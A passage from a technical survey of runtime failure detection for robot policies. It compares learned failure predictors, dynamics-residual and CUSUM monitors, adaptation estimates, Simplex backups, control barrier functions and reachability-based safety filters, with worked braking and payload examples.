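They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Chance is 50%. With the best score chosen separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on hardware, so a developer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat less. The density estimate was the most consistent choice, with the best result in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons and 5 of 12 on hardware. It usually raised an alarm before the average successful run would have finished. It took about 0.04 seconds per step on the peg task, against 1.45 seconds for the consistency check, which was too slow to run on the physical robots. The learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and less on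 the images.

FIPER is the two-warning detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Its random network distillation predictor learns from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one, using features from the policy's own image encoder. Each time the policy plans, FIPER computes the novelty of the observation, samples a batch of plans and computes their entropy. It sums each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so that a single unusual image or high-entropy batch does not trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

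The developers tested FIPER on sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block in simulation, and on folding a rope and pushing a chair with physical robots. They changed object sizes, shapes and starting positions to cause failures. FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.69 for the density estimate, 0.68 for Sentinel's consistency check and 0.61 for distance to clusters. Its balanced accuracy was 0.96 on chair pushing but only 0.66 on block sorting, where the density estimate reached 0.67. On failed runs, FIPER's alarms came on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 35% for the density estimate and 42% for the consistency check.

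These headline figures use a separate limit at each time step, which the false alarm guarantee does not cover. The developers also compared other thresholds and averaged the results over targets from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
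| Both warnings | time-varying, guaranteed for whole runs | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both warnings | constant, guaranteed for whole runs | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either warning | constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

FIPER's high reported detection rate came with false alarms on about a third of successful runs. The false-alarm rate exceeded its target even for thresholds with a guarantee. The tests included successful runs under changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The developers also used the same runs to train the novelty score and set its threshold, which the proof does not strictly allow. They chose the window lengths and threshold type that scored best on the test tasks, so performance on a new task may be lower.

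Raising an alarm only when both scores are high produces no more false alarms than using either score alone, but it misses any failure that shows up in only one of them. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead raises an alarm when either of two scores is high. With a 5% false alarm target for each score, this rule can produce false alarms on up to 10% of familiar runs.

Their novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of features from the last layer of a vision-language-action model, measured against the data used to fine-tune it. They calculate it for each step of the plan and use the largest value. The other score compares the hand positions in successive plans and divides the average gap by the range of movement in the new plan, so a 1 cm gap counts for more in a slow, precise movement. Heavy smoothing keeps a single change of plan from causing an alarm. Neither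 score needs a batch of sampled plans, and together they added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered scenes, and on six physical tasks with about 80 runs each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows what share of alarms is correct as the detector catches more failures. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of runs that fail.

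| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Gap between successive plans | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Either of these two | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Entropy of 32 sampled plans | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sentinel's consistency check, 32 samples | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The combination was slightly less accurate than the plan gap alone, but with X-VLA it caught failures earlier. Its main advantage was that it rarely did badly, whereas Sentinel's check was nearly perfect with one policy and poor with the other. On the physical tasks, the combination's scores still varied widely. With π0.5, it scored 0.96 on a precise stacking task and 0.63 on a cup task that people had demonstrated in several different ways. The plan gap worked well for jerky movements, and Mahalanobis distance worked better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. Both can miss failures in which the robot confidently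 stops or ignores its instruction, which Sentinel calls task progression failures.

### Detectors trained on labelled failures

A detector can also learn directly from failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network, or probe, on many runs labelled as successes or failures. The probe reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model and outputs a failure score. In a plot of the activations, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that a probe could detect failure on tasks absent from its training data.

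The developers tested this by withholding some tasks from the probe during training. Averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the AUROC of the two versions of the probe fell from 0.81–0.82 on the training tasks to 0.77–0.78 on the withheld tasks. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis score fell further, from 0.80 to 0.67. That score also used labelled failures, because it subtracted the distance to failed runs from the distance to successful ones, so the result does not show how a detector trained only on successes would have done. The test was fairly mild because the withheld tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks.

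Mahato and Ren found a larger drop when the image changed. They trained a probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, using OpenVLA's activations from runs with the black rectangle. Its AUROC was 0.972 on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on new runs. On images that shifted as if the camera were shaking, the AUROC was 0.689. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores, the probe also gave 3.3 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some of those runs presumably failed, so not every warning was false.

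Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the *SAFE* probe under changes such as clutter, new objects and different lighting. They then trained the probe and set its threshold on data that also included runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions. Their F1 score, averaged over nine false alarm targets from 10% to 90%, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

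| Policy and setting | Call every run a failure | *SAFE* probe | With added runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, physical robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped in every case, but with π0 on the physical robot, both versions scored below the result of simply labelling every run a failure. More than half of those test runs failed, which favours that rule, and the averages include very loose and very strict thresholds. The probes for the physical robot were trained on fewer than 100 runs per policy. Developers must choose the added changes in advance, and Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse when the robot meets a change outside that set.

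## Detecting changed dynamics from prediction errors and adaptation estimates

The example four-legged robot's camera images and planned steps can look the same on ice as on wet concrete, but when it brakes on ice, its body slows less. A monitor can detect such differences, even when the observations look ordinary and the policy's plans are consistent, by predicting the result of each action and comparing the prediction with what the sensors measure next.

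### The dynamics residual

A *dynamics model* f takes the robot's state sₜ (joint angles, speeds, body tilt) and its action aₜ and predicts the next state. The *dynamics residual* is the difference between the measured motion and the prediction:

rₜ = sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)

Developers can derive f from the laws of mechanics or learn it by training a network on normal runs. Suppose the example robot's model assumes a mass of 12 kg, and a 30 N push drives the body forward. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the model predicts 2.5 m/s². But the robot is carrying 8 kg of added equipment, so its true mass is 20 kg and the sensors measure 1.5 m/s², giving a residual of −1.0 m/s². A novelty detector that checked only the acceleration could miss the problem, because 1.5 m/s² is ordinary for a walking robot and is abnormal here only because a 30 N push produced it.

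A large residual does not always mean that something has changed. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some motion is hard to predict even under normal conditions. They compare each error score cₜ with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the scores at the same step of normal runs:

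zₜ = |cₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Suppose the error is normally 0.5 ± 0.1 when a foot lands and 0.1 ± 0.02 while it swings. An error of 0.5 then gives a z-score of 0 at landing and 20 in mid-swing. In simulated tests built on *OOD-RL-Bench*, alarms came about 16 steps sooner with this correction than with a single correction for the whole run. The method assumes that every run follows roughly the same timetable. A robot that walks wherever an operator sends it doesn't follow one, so its developers would need another reference, such as the phase of the stride.

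Mittag and colleagues also trained a second network to predict backwards, from the new state to the old one. They hoped that subtracting one score from the other would cancel the difficulty common to both predictions. They found no benefit and recommend using the forward prediction alone.

### The smallest error among many predictions

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use an ensemble as the dynamics model. They run the finished policy under normal conditions and train five networks on random resamples of the recorded motion. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. At each step the monitor draws 200 samples from each network's prediction, which gives 1,000 possible next states. The error of sample j, for a state of n numbers, is

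dⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝⱼ,ᵢ − sᵢ)²

where ŝⱼ,ᵢ is the sampled value and sᵢ the measured one. The anomaly score is the smallest of the 1,000 errors:

h = minⱼ dⱼ

Taking the smallest squared error among the samples allows for normal motion with several possible outcomes. Suppose a foot lands on a loose stone that can roll either way, and half of the samples predict a body tilt of 1° to the left and half 1° to the right. If the body tilts 1° to the left, the smallest squared error is 0, while the average is 2 even though half of the samples were exactly right. If the body tilts 3° to the left, which no sample predicted, the smallest squared error is 4. With enough samples, one would land near almost any outcome and the score would approach zero even during a fault, but Haider and colleagues did not see this with the number they used.

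They also tried using the spread of the samples as the score, without comparing the samples to the measured motion. This score did worse on all four simulated tasks, and no better than chance on two of them. They suggest that the networks often agree on overconfident mistakes, as ensembles of policies can.

Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, report a more favourable result for predicted spread. They trained a dynamics model for a four-legged robot in an undisturbed simulation, then applied a disturbance absent from training after 200 steps and plotted the model's predicted standard deviation σ beside its actual error. They describe the correlation as strong, but they show it only as a plot and give no coefficient. Their system feeds the predicted next observation μ to the policy as a reference, and reduces its weight when σ is high:

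reference = (1 − norm(σ)) · μ

where norm(σ) is σ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The robot coped better with unfamiliar heavy payloads when the system included this adjustment. It is a gradual correction, though, and Xiao and colleagues did not test σ as an alarm with a threshold.

The two results are compatible. A network computes σ before the action's outcome is known, so a sudden push cannot affect σ until it has changed the robot's state. If the new state differs enough from the training data, σ may then rise along with the error. An unexpectedly heavy payload might never move the robot into such a state, in which case σ would stay low despite a large residual.

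The ensemble score responds to the size of the change in dynamics, not to how much the change harms the policy. When Haider and colleagues changed body mass or motor commands by about 1%, the detector did little better than chance, but the policies were unaffected, so no alarm was needed. Large changes usually harmed the policies. The exception was a policy that balanced a pole on a cart, which lost only 2% of its reward under severe disturbances. The detector still separated disturbed from normal steps almost perfectly in that case, so most of its alarms would have been false if the goal were to detect failure.

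Setting the threshold at the largest error in the normal validation runs worked reasonably well on three tasks with runs of 150 to 200 steps. On the fourth, with runs of 1,000 steps, the threshold was too high because the larger number of readings included more extreme peaks. A threshold set at a fixed percentile of the errors does not rise in this way as developers collect more data.

### Adding up small errors

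A worn gear may change each step so slightly that no single residual looks abnormal. Averaging recent scores can reveal the change. If the noise at each step is independent, averaging 20 scores divides its standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5, while a lasting shift keeps its full size. Mittag and colleagues found that averaging over 20 steps, compared with using single scores, raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at a medium severity but increased the average detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, the extra four steps would take 0.08 seconds. Averaging also dilutes short events, so a jolt that raises the score by 10 for one step raises the 20-step average by only 0.5.

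The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, compute

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t and Ā is its average in normal runs. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the score normally averages 0.10, the single-step threshold is 0.20 and the worn gear raises the score to a steady 0.15. No single score ever triggers an alarm, but the sum grows by 0.05 per step and passes a τ of 0.5 at the eleventh step. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up credit that would hide a later fault.

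Nasvytis and colleagues choose τ much like a conformal threshold, using the highest sum from each held-out normal episode. For a target false alarm rate of 1% of episodes, τ is the 99th percentile of these peaks. Their printed procedure computes the peaks without the reset to zero that the live monitor uses. The reset can only raise a peak, so following the procedure literally should produce more false alarms than the target.

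Subtracting exactly the normal average also causes false alarms on long runs. Ordinary noise pushes the sum up about as hard as down, and because the sum cannot fall below zero, it eventually crosses any threshold by chance. The usual remedy is to subtract slightly more than the average. In the gear example, subtracting an extra 0.02 makes the sum grow by 0.03 per step, so the alarm comes at the seventeenth step.

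CUSUM works only if the fault raises the average score. Nasvytis and colleagues simulated disturbances that did not raise it. They kept the noise the same size but made each error resemble an earlier one. Errors of +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1 have the same squares as four errors of +0.1, but only the second series pushes the robot steadily in one direction. Dirt on a camera lens can cause such repeated errors. In most of these tests, detection using the ensemble's one-step error was close to chance, and adding CUSUM often gave no alarm until at or near the end of the run.

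The detector from Nasvytis and colleagues instead computes statistics over the last ten observations, including how strongly each value correlates with earlier ones, and scores how unusual those statistics are. It did much better on the repeated errors, but the ensemble was generally better at detecting sudden, severe changes. They suggest combining the two.

### Predicting several seconds ahead

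Small errors also become easier to detect if the model predicts further into the future. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) does this with a network that forecasts several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. Suppose a robot's acceleration is consistently 0.1 m/s² lower than predicted. The predicted speed is wrong by only 0.002 m/s after one step of 0.02 seconds, but after three seconds it is wrong by 0.3 m/s and the predicted position by 0.45 m. The model's inaccuracies grow in the same way, which is why Haider and colleagues predicted only one step ahead.

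*Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Marco, Morley and Tomlin, 2023) tested three-second predictions on a physical Go1, a small four-legged robot, as it walked around a circle 3 metres across. The predictions came from a *Gaussian process*, a model that represents a distribution of functions that could explain the data. The model used only the robot's position, heading and commanded forward and turning speeds, and learned from 10 minutes of walking on flat ground.

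Ten times a second, the monitor draws R = 20 functions from this distribution and uses each one to simulate the next H = 30 time steps. It then compares the simulated states x̃ with the measured states x:

L = (1/R) Σᵣ Σₕ ‖xₜ₊ₕ − x̃ₜ₊ₕ⁽ʳ⁾‖² / (2σₙ²) + constant

where σₙ² is the variance of the sensor noise. The score averages over all 20 simulations, unlike the ensemble score, which takes the smallest error. It therefore rises when the simulations are wrong and also when they are widely scattered. A complete score needs three seconds of measurements, which is far too slow to prevent a fall on ice.

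Marco and colleagues attached a rope that pulled the robot off course, laid rocks on part of the path and poked the robot with a pole. A Gaussian process's *kernel* determines which situations it treats as similar. They learned the new kernel from the robot's own motion, while the comparison model used a standard one. The table gives the share of time steps that each model flagged.

| Condition | Learned kernel | Standard kernel |
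|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope pulling | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocky terrain | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Poking | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The learned kernel clearly separated normal from disturbed walking, while the standard kernel hardly did, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the dynamics model. Even a perfect monitor would not have flagged every step of the disturbed runs, because the rope was slack for part of the path and the rocks covered only a section of it, so the percentages for those runs are not detection rates.

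The true false alarm rate is probably higher than 1.8%, because Marco and colleagues describe the normal walking as training data. Even at 1.8%, a monitor that scores ten steps a second would raise a false alarm every 5.6 seconds on average. They also normalised the scores after the experiment using all four conditions, while a live monitor would have to fix its scale before any disturbance occurred. Motion-capture cameras supplied the robot's position, and a robot outdoors would have to rely on a less accurate estimate from its own sensors. The test does show that a residual can reveal several kinds of disturbance absent from the training data.

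### Inferring hidden properties from motion

Some policies already contain a part that responds to changed dynamics. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which a network called an adaptation module estimates the effect of friction, payload and similar properties from recent motion and passes the estimate to the walking policy. A robot's joints never move exactly as commanded, and the module uses this mismatch, which depends on the load and the ground, to make its estimate.

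Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 true properties e, including the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses them into a code z of eight numbers, and the policy chooses an action from the code, the robot's state x and its previous action:

z = μ(e),  aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the code keeps whatever helps the policy to act well. A physical robot has no access to e. In the second stage, the adaptation module φ therefore learns to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

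ẑ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

The module is trained to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖² in simulation, where the true code z is available. The simulated robot walks using the module's estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles as well as smooth walking.

In simulated tests with properties that changed during each run, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of runs with the module, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% with the true code. A version that estimated the 17 properties themselves succeeded in only 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that exact estimates are difficult to obtain and unnecessary for good control.

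The length of the motion history varies between robots. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses about two seconds for a two-legged robot. For about two seconds after a sudden change, a history of that length still includes some motion from before the change.

### The estimate as an alarm

Developers could turn such a code into an alarm in several ways. They could run the encoder on thousands of simulated worlds from the training ranges, fit a density estimate to the resulting codes, and raise an alarm when the live code is improbable under that estimate. They could measure the distance from the live code to the nearest training code. They could also give the code to a dynamics model as an extra input and check whether prediction error remains.

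Kumar and colleagues used the code for control and did not test it as an alarm. Their most relevant evidence is one trial in which the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet. When it began to slip, the two plotted numbers from the code changed, and they did not return to their earlier values after it regained its stride. This suggests that the code can be used to detect a slippery floor, but the trial does not show that it can be used to detect an unfamiliar one, because training had included friction coefficients as low as 0.05. The robot also crossed the oil successfully in 90% of runs, so stopping it whenever the code changed would usually have been unnecessary.

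A density alarm could also fail to fire, because the adaptation module learned only to output codes from the training environments and may output one of them under conditions absent from training. An unusual code would not prove danger either. Training covered payloads of up to 6 kg, yet the physical robot carried 12 kg, its own body weight, with a high success rate. An alarm set at the training limit would have stopped it at half that load.

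Range checks are easier on estimates of named physical properties, such as payload mass, than on a latent code without units. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength from recent motion, and supplies the estimates to the policy and the dynamics model. In the simulated tasks plotted in the paper, the estimates came within 5% of the true values after a few steps. Variants without the separate estimation network sometimes took more than 500 steps or settled on wrong values.

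The training ranges were explicit, such as 0.1 to 2 times the normal mass for a pendulum, so an alarm for estimates outside them would be simple to add. But the alarm would depend on what the estimator outputs when the true values are beyond those ranges, and Byrd and colleagues report no test of this. They also expect legged robots to be harder, because there may be no setting of the hidden properties that reproduces the real dynamics precisely, as with the sloshing water tank.

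The 30 N push shows why behaviour beyond the training range matters. The example robot weighs 12 kg and trained with payloads of up to 3 kg, so the largest total mass in training was 15 kg. Its mass is now 20 kg, so the measured acceleration is 1.5 m/s².

| Mass used by the model | Predicted acceleration | Residual | Is the estimate above 15 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg, fixed | 2.5 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² | no estimate |
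| 15 kg, estimator stuck at its training limit | 2.0 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² | no |
| 20 kg, estimated correctly | 1.5 m/s² | 0 | yes |

If the estimator correctly outputs 20 kg, the residual drops to zero and only the estimate can trigger the alarm. If it saturates at 15 kg, the residual falls by half. If the monitor fires when the residual exceeds 0.8 m/s² or the estimated mass exceeds 15 kg, the saturated estimator prevents both alarms, even though the robot is carrying almost three times its maximum training payload.

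Developers can avoid this by keeping a second, fixed model that assumes 12 kg. At a permitted mass of 15 kg, its residual would be −0.5 m/s², which is within the threshold, while at 20 kg it would be −1.0 m/s², which triggers the alarm. Because its threshold has to tolerate every permitted payload, the fixed model is less sensitive to small faults than a model that adapts.

### Faults and hazards that leave no residual

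Feedback control can hide a fault. Suppose a motor loses 20% of its torque and the controller compensates by commanding 25% more. The leg then moves normally, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A monitor that checks only the motion misses the fault, but a dynamics model that takes the commanded torque as input predicts faster movement, which leaves a residual between the predicted and measured motion. Likewise, the pole-balancing policy of Haider and colleagues corrected disturbances so well that the robot stayed in familiar states, and detectors that used only the states performed poorly.

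The faults that the residual can reveal therefore depend on the monitor's inputs. The Go1 monitor took commanded walking speeds as input, which the manufacturer's controller turned into leg movements. If that controller compensated fully for a weak motor, the robot would still walk at the commanded speed and the residual would be small. The fault would become visible only when the motor could not supply the torque the controller needed. For example, on a slope that requires 90% of a healthy motor's maximum torque, the weakened motor would have to deliver 112% of its own maximum.

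Logging commands instead of executed actions can also hide a fault. In the stuck-motor tests of Mittag and colleagues, the detector received the commanded action rather than the one the motor carried out, so it could detect the fault only from the resulting motion. If a knee jams while the robot stands still, the commanded and actual angles can be identical, and no residual appears until the robot tries to take a step.

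Different causes can have the same effect on motion. If the 12 kg robot carries no payload but drags a snagged cable that pulls back with 12 N, the net force is 18 N and the acceleration is again 1.5 m/s². An estimator that allows only for changes in mass would report 20 kg and leave no residual. A harder push could distinguish the two causes. At 60 N, a 20 kg robot accelerates at 3 m/s² and the robot with the cable at 4 m/s². The forces in ordinary walking may not vary enough to do this. Kumar and colleagues regard the ambiguity as harmless for control, since properties with identical effects can share one code. It matters more for a fallback controller, because backing up might free a snagged cable but would not reduce an excessive load.

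A robot can also enter an unfamiliar situation while its motion remains predictable. If it walks on firm, level ground towards a staircase it has never trained on, its motion matches the model's predictions until it reaches the stairs. Mittag and colleagues added a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, which is meant to detect such situations. The score did not improve detection, but their main tests used corrupted sensor readings or jammed motors rather than a healthy robot in a new place.

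Prediction errors and adaptation estimates can't reveal a hazard until it affects the robot's motion, which may not happen until contact or even until the ground gives way. Thin ice can support a robot's first steps exactly as thick ice would, so the residual stays small and the adaptation module has nothing to detect until a leg breaks through. Kumar and colleagues found that their robot, which had no camera, sometimes failed after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once, and they recommend adding vision.

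*Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* (2024) trains a network to predict physical properties of the ground from camera images. The training labels come only from places the robot's feet have touched, but the network outputs values for the whole image, including sky and trees, so a reconstruction-error score marks areas that look different from the labelled ones. This score could warn the robot about unfamiliar-looking ground before it steps there. However, it may miss thin ice if the robot has already walked on thick ice, because the two can look the same from above.

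## Safety filters and the switch to a backup controller

An alarm helps only if the robot can still avoid the failure. Unlike novelty scores and prediction errors, safety filters and the older Simplex architecture check for this. They test whether the policy's next action would take the robot to a state from which a trusted backup controller could no longer keep it safe. The test doesn't depend on why the policy chose the action, so a filter can stop the robot whether a smeared camera lens or a software bug made the policy steer towards a wall. But the test relies on a model of how the robot moves, and that model can be wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

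### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply the Simplex architecture to neural networks. It pairs a policy that has no safety guarantee with a safe controller that is simple enough to analyse. A safety monitor triggers the switch to the safe controller, which typically stops the robot or applies classical control techniques. Engineers need proofs only for the safe controller and the monitor, so the policy can be a neural network of any size. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose the same arrangement for robots that use large pretrained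 models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

The guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the monitor run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. Nesti and colleagues therefore run the policy and the safe controller in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a delay in the policy's software or a cyber-attack on it does not disable the backup.

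### Recoverable sets and regions of attraction

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition exactly. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable set R contains only admissible states, and a robot that starts in R under the backup controller stays in R:

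if x(0) ∈ R, then x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ 0

An admissible state can lie outside R. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s towards a wall 10 cm away has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it brings the robot to a target, such as standing still or following a planned path. This differs from the recoverable set. A backup that makes a drone circle safely forever never reaches a target, while one that returns a robot to its path may first swing it through a wall. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, therefore require both safety and convergence:

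A = { x(0) : x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, and x(t) approaches G }

where S is the set of safe states and G is the target set. Both conditions must hold for every parameter value that the designers considered, such as every curvature of the path.

Engineers often find part of the region from which the backup controller can recover by using a *Lyapunov function* W(x), an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls while the controller runs. If W falls everywhere in the set where W(x) ≤ c, a robot that starts in that set cannot leave it, much as a ball rolling in a bowl cannot climb above its starting height. The set is usually an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, and can omit many states from which the controller would recover. Underestimating the region makes the monitor switch earlier than necessary, while overestimating it makes the switch come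 too late.

The monitor also checks only at intervals. A common remedy is to shrink R by the furthest the state can move in one interval. At 1.5 m/s and 50 checks a second, the robot moves 3 cm between checks, so the switching boundary must be at least 3 cm further from the wall.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the policy's action completely. A filter based on a *control barrier function* instead changes the action as little as possible. Designers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, show how a limit on the rate of change of h keeps the robot in the set. In its simplest form, with a positive constant α, the limit is

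dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The limit on how fast h may fall is loose far from the boundary, where h is large, and tightens until h may not fall at all at the boundary, where it is zero, so the robot cannot cross. At every step, the filter finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that stays within this limit.

For a robot moving at speed v towards a wall d metres away, with maximum braking b, a suitable choice is

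h = d − v² / (2b)

which is the gap that would remain after full braking. With α = 1 per second, the condition limits the robot's acceleration a to

a ≤ b (h/v − 1)

If the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², h is 1.625 m when the wall is 2 m away, and the filter allows the robot to accelerate at up to 0.25 m/s². At 1 m and the same speed, h is 0.625 m and the robot must brake at 1.75 m/s² or more. When h reaches zero, only full braking satisfies the condition.

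The simpler choice h = d would not work, because it could require the robot to slow down faster than its brakes allow. Jäger and colleagues say that constructing a valid h for nonlinear systems with limited controls is an open problem. They also warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the filter on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears the motors.

One way to smooth the transition is to mix the two actions. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use

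action = (1 − λ) · policy action + λ · safe action

where λ rises from 0 to 1 with the risk. They tested this in simulation and on a physical cart that balances a pole. Mixing has its own danger, because two actions that are each safe can cancel out. If the policy steers 30° left around a post and the backup steers 30° right, an equal mix drives straight into the post.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

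*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the recoverable set from a model, so designers do not have to guess the right h. They supply a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states, and a model f that predicts the next state. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical margin. The computation then finds the value function V that satisfies

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always takes the best available action. If V(s) is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does.

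A robot that can only brake, at 3 m/s², and starts at 1.5 m/s needs 0.375 m to stop if it reacts instantly. If the wall is 0.6 m away, the robot can stop 0.225 m short of it, so V is 0.225. If the wall is 0.3 m away, the current margin ℓ is still positive at 0.3, but V is −0.075 because the robot needs 0.075 m more than it has.

The value function also defines the backup controller, which always chooses the action that leads to the highest V. A filter lets the policy act while the predicted V stays above a small threshold, and otherwise uses the backup's action. In the model, no other backup can recover from more states.

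The exact method takes a lot of computation because it divides the state space into a grid. With 100 values for each state variable, three variables need a million grid points and twelve need 10²⁴. For robots with many joints, or for camera images, engineers approximate V with a neural network and lose the formal guarantee.

### Braking on a floor that differs from the model

The illustrative four-legged robot walks towards a wall at 1.5 m/s. Its filter uses a model in which the robot brakes at 3 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The stopping distance in the model is

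1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 m

so the filter starts to brake when the wall is 0.525 m away. On a dry floor, the robot stops just in time.

On a wet, polished floor the feet can provide only 1.5 m/s². Nothing in the filter's inputs reveals this, so it brakes at the same point. The robot covers 0.15 m during the reaction time and has 0.375 m left. It hits the wall at

√(1.5² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.375) ≈ 1.06 m/s

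The robot would have needed 0.90 m to stop. The error soon shows up in the filter's own calculation. After 10 cm of braking, the robot is still moving at 1.40 m/s with 27.5 cm left, but by the filter's model it needs 32.5 cm to stop. The filter has no better action to choose, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can. A dynamics residual would come too late for the same reason.

Designers could assume braking of only 1.5 m/s² everywhere. The filter would then intervene 0.90 m from the wall on every floor, including the many where 0.525 m is enough. On ice that allows braking of only 1 m/s², the robot would still hit the wall at 0.87 m/s. A filter that cannot distinguish between two floors can allow only actions that are safe on both, so covering each slipperier floor makes the robot slower on all of them.

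*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, a disturbed robot stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set. Designers therefore need to leave a margin around the obstacle, which they can choose only for disturbances whose size they can bound.

### A verified backup on a physical robot

Jäger and colleagues measured how such a mismatch affects a Simplex system. Their wheeled robot, intended for pavement deliveries, had to stay within 1 m of its path. It had two backup controllers, both of which steered towards a point further along the path. One drove at up to 1.0 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at up to 1.5 m/s and recovered faster on average.

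Before deployment, a program calculated the positions and headings from which each of the two backups could recover, for each range of path curvature. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and predicts the state that the main controller's action would produce. It allows the action if at least one backup could recover from that state. Otherwise, the last backup that passed the check takes control, and it can switch to the faster backup as the robot nears the path. The main controller resumes once the robot returns to a smaller set of states around the path.

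The first test was a simulation that used the same equations as the recovery calculation. In each of 4,000 runs, the main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. With a prediction of one control step (0.05 seconds), the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. Having two backups also gave the main controller more freedom. The robot drifted an average of 0.44 m before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower backup and 0.39 m with only the faster one.

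The guarantee failed when the robot's motion no longer matched the equations. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, the same 0.05-second prediction let the robot stray by 1.8 to 3.3 m. Jäger and colleagues then injected faults into the physical robot as it followed circular paths. The table adds up their results for three curvatures, with each backup alone and with both together.

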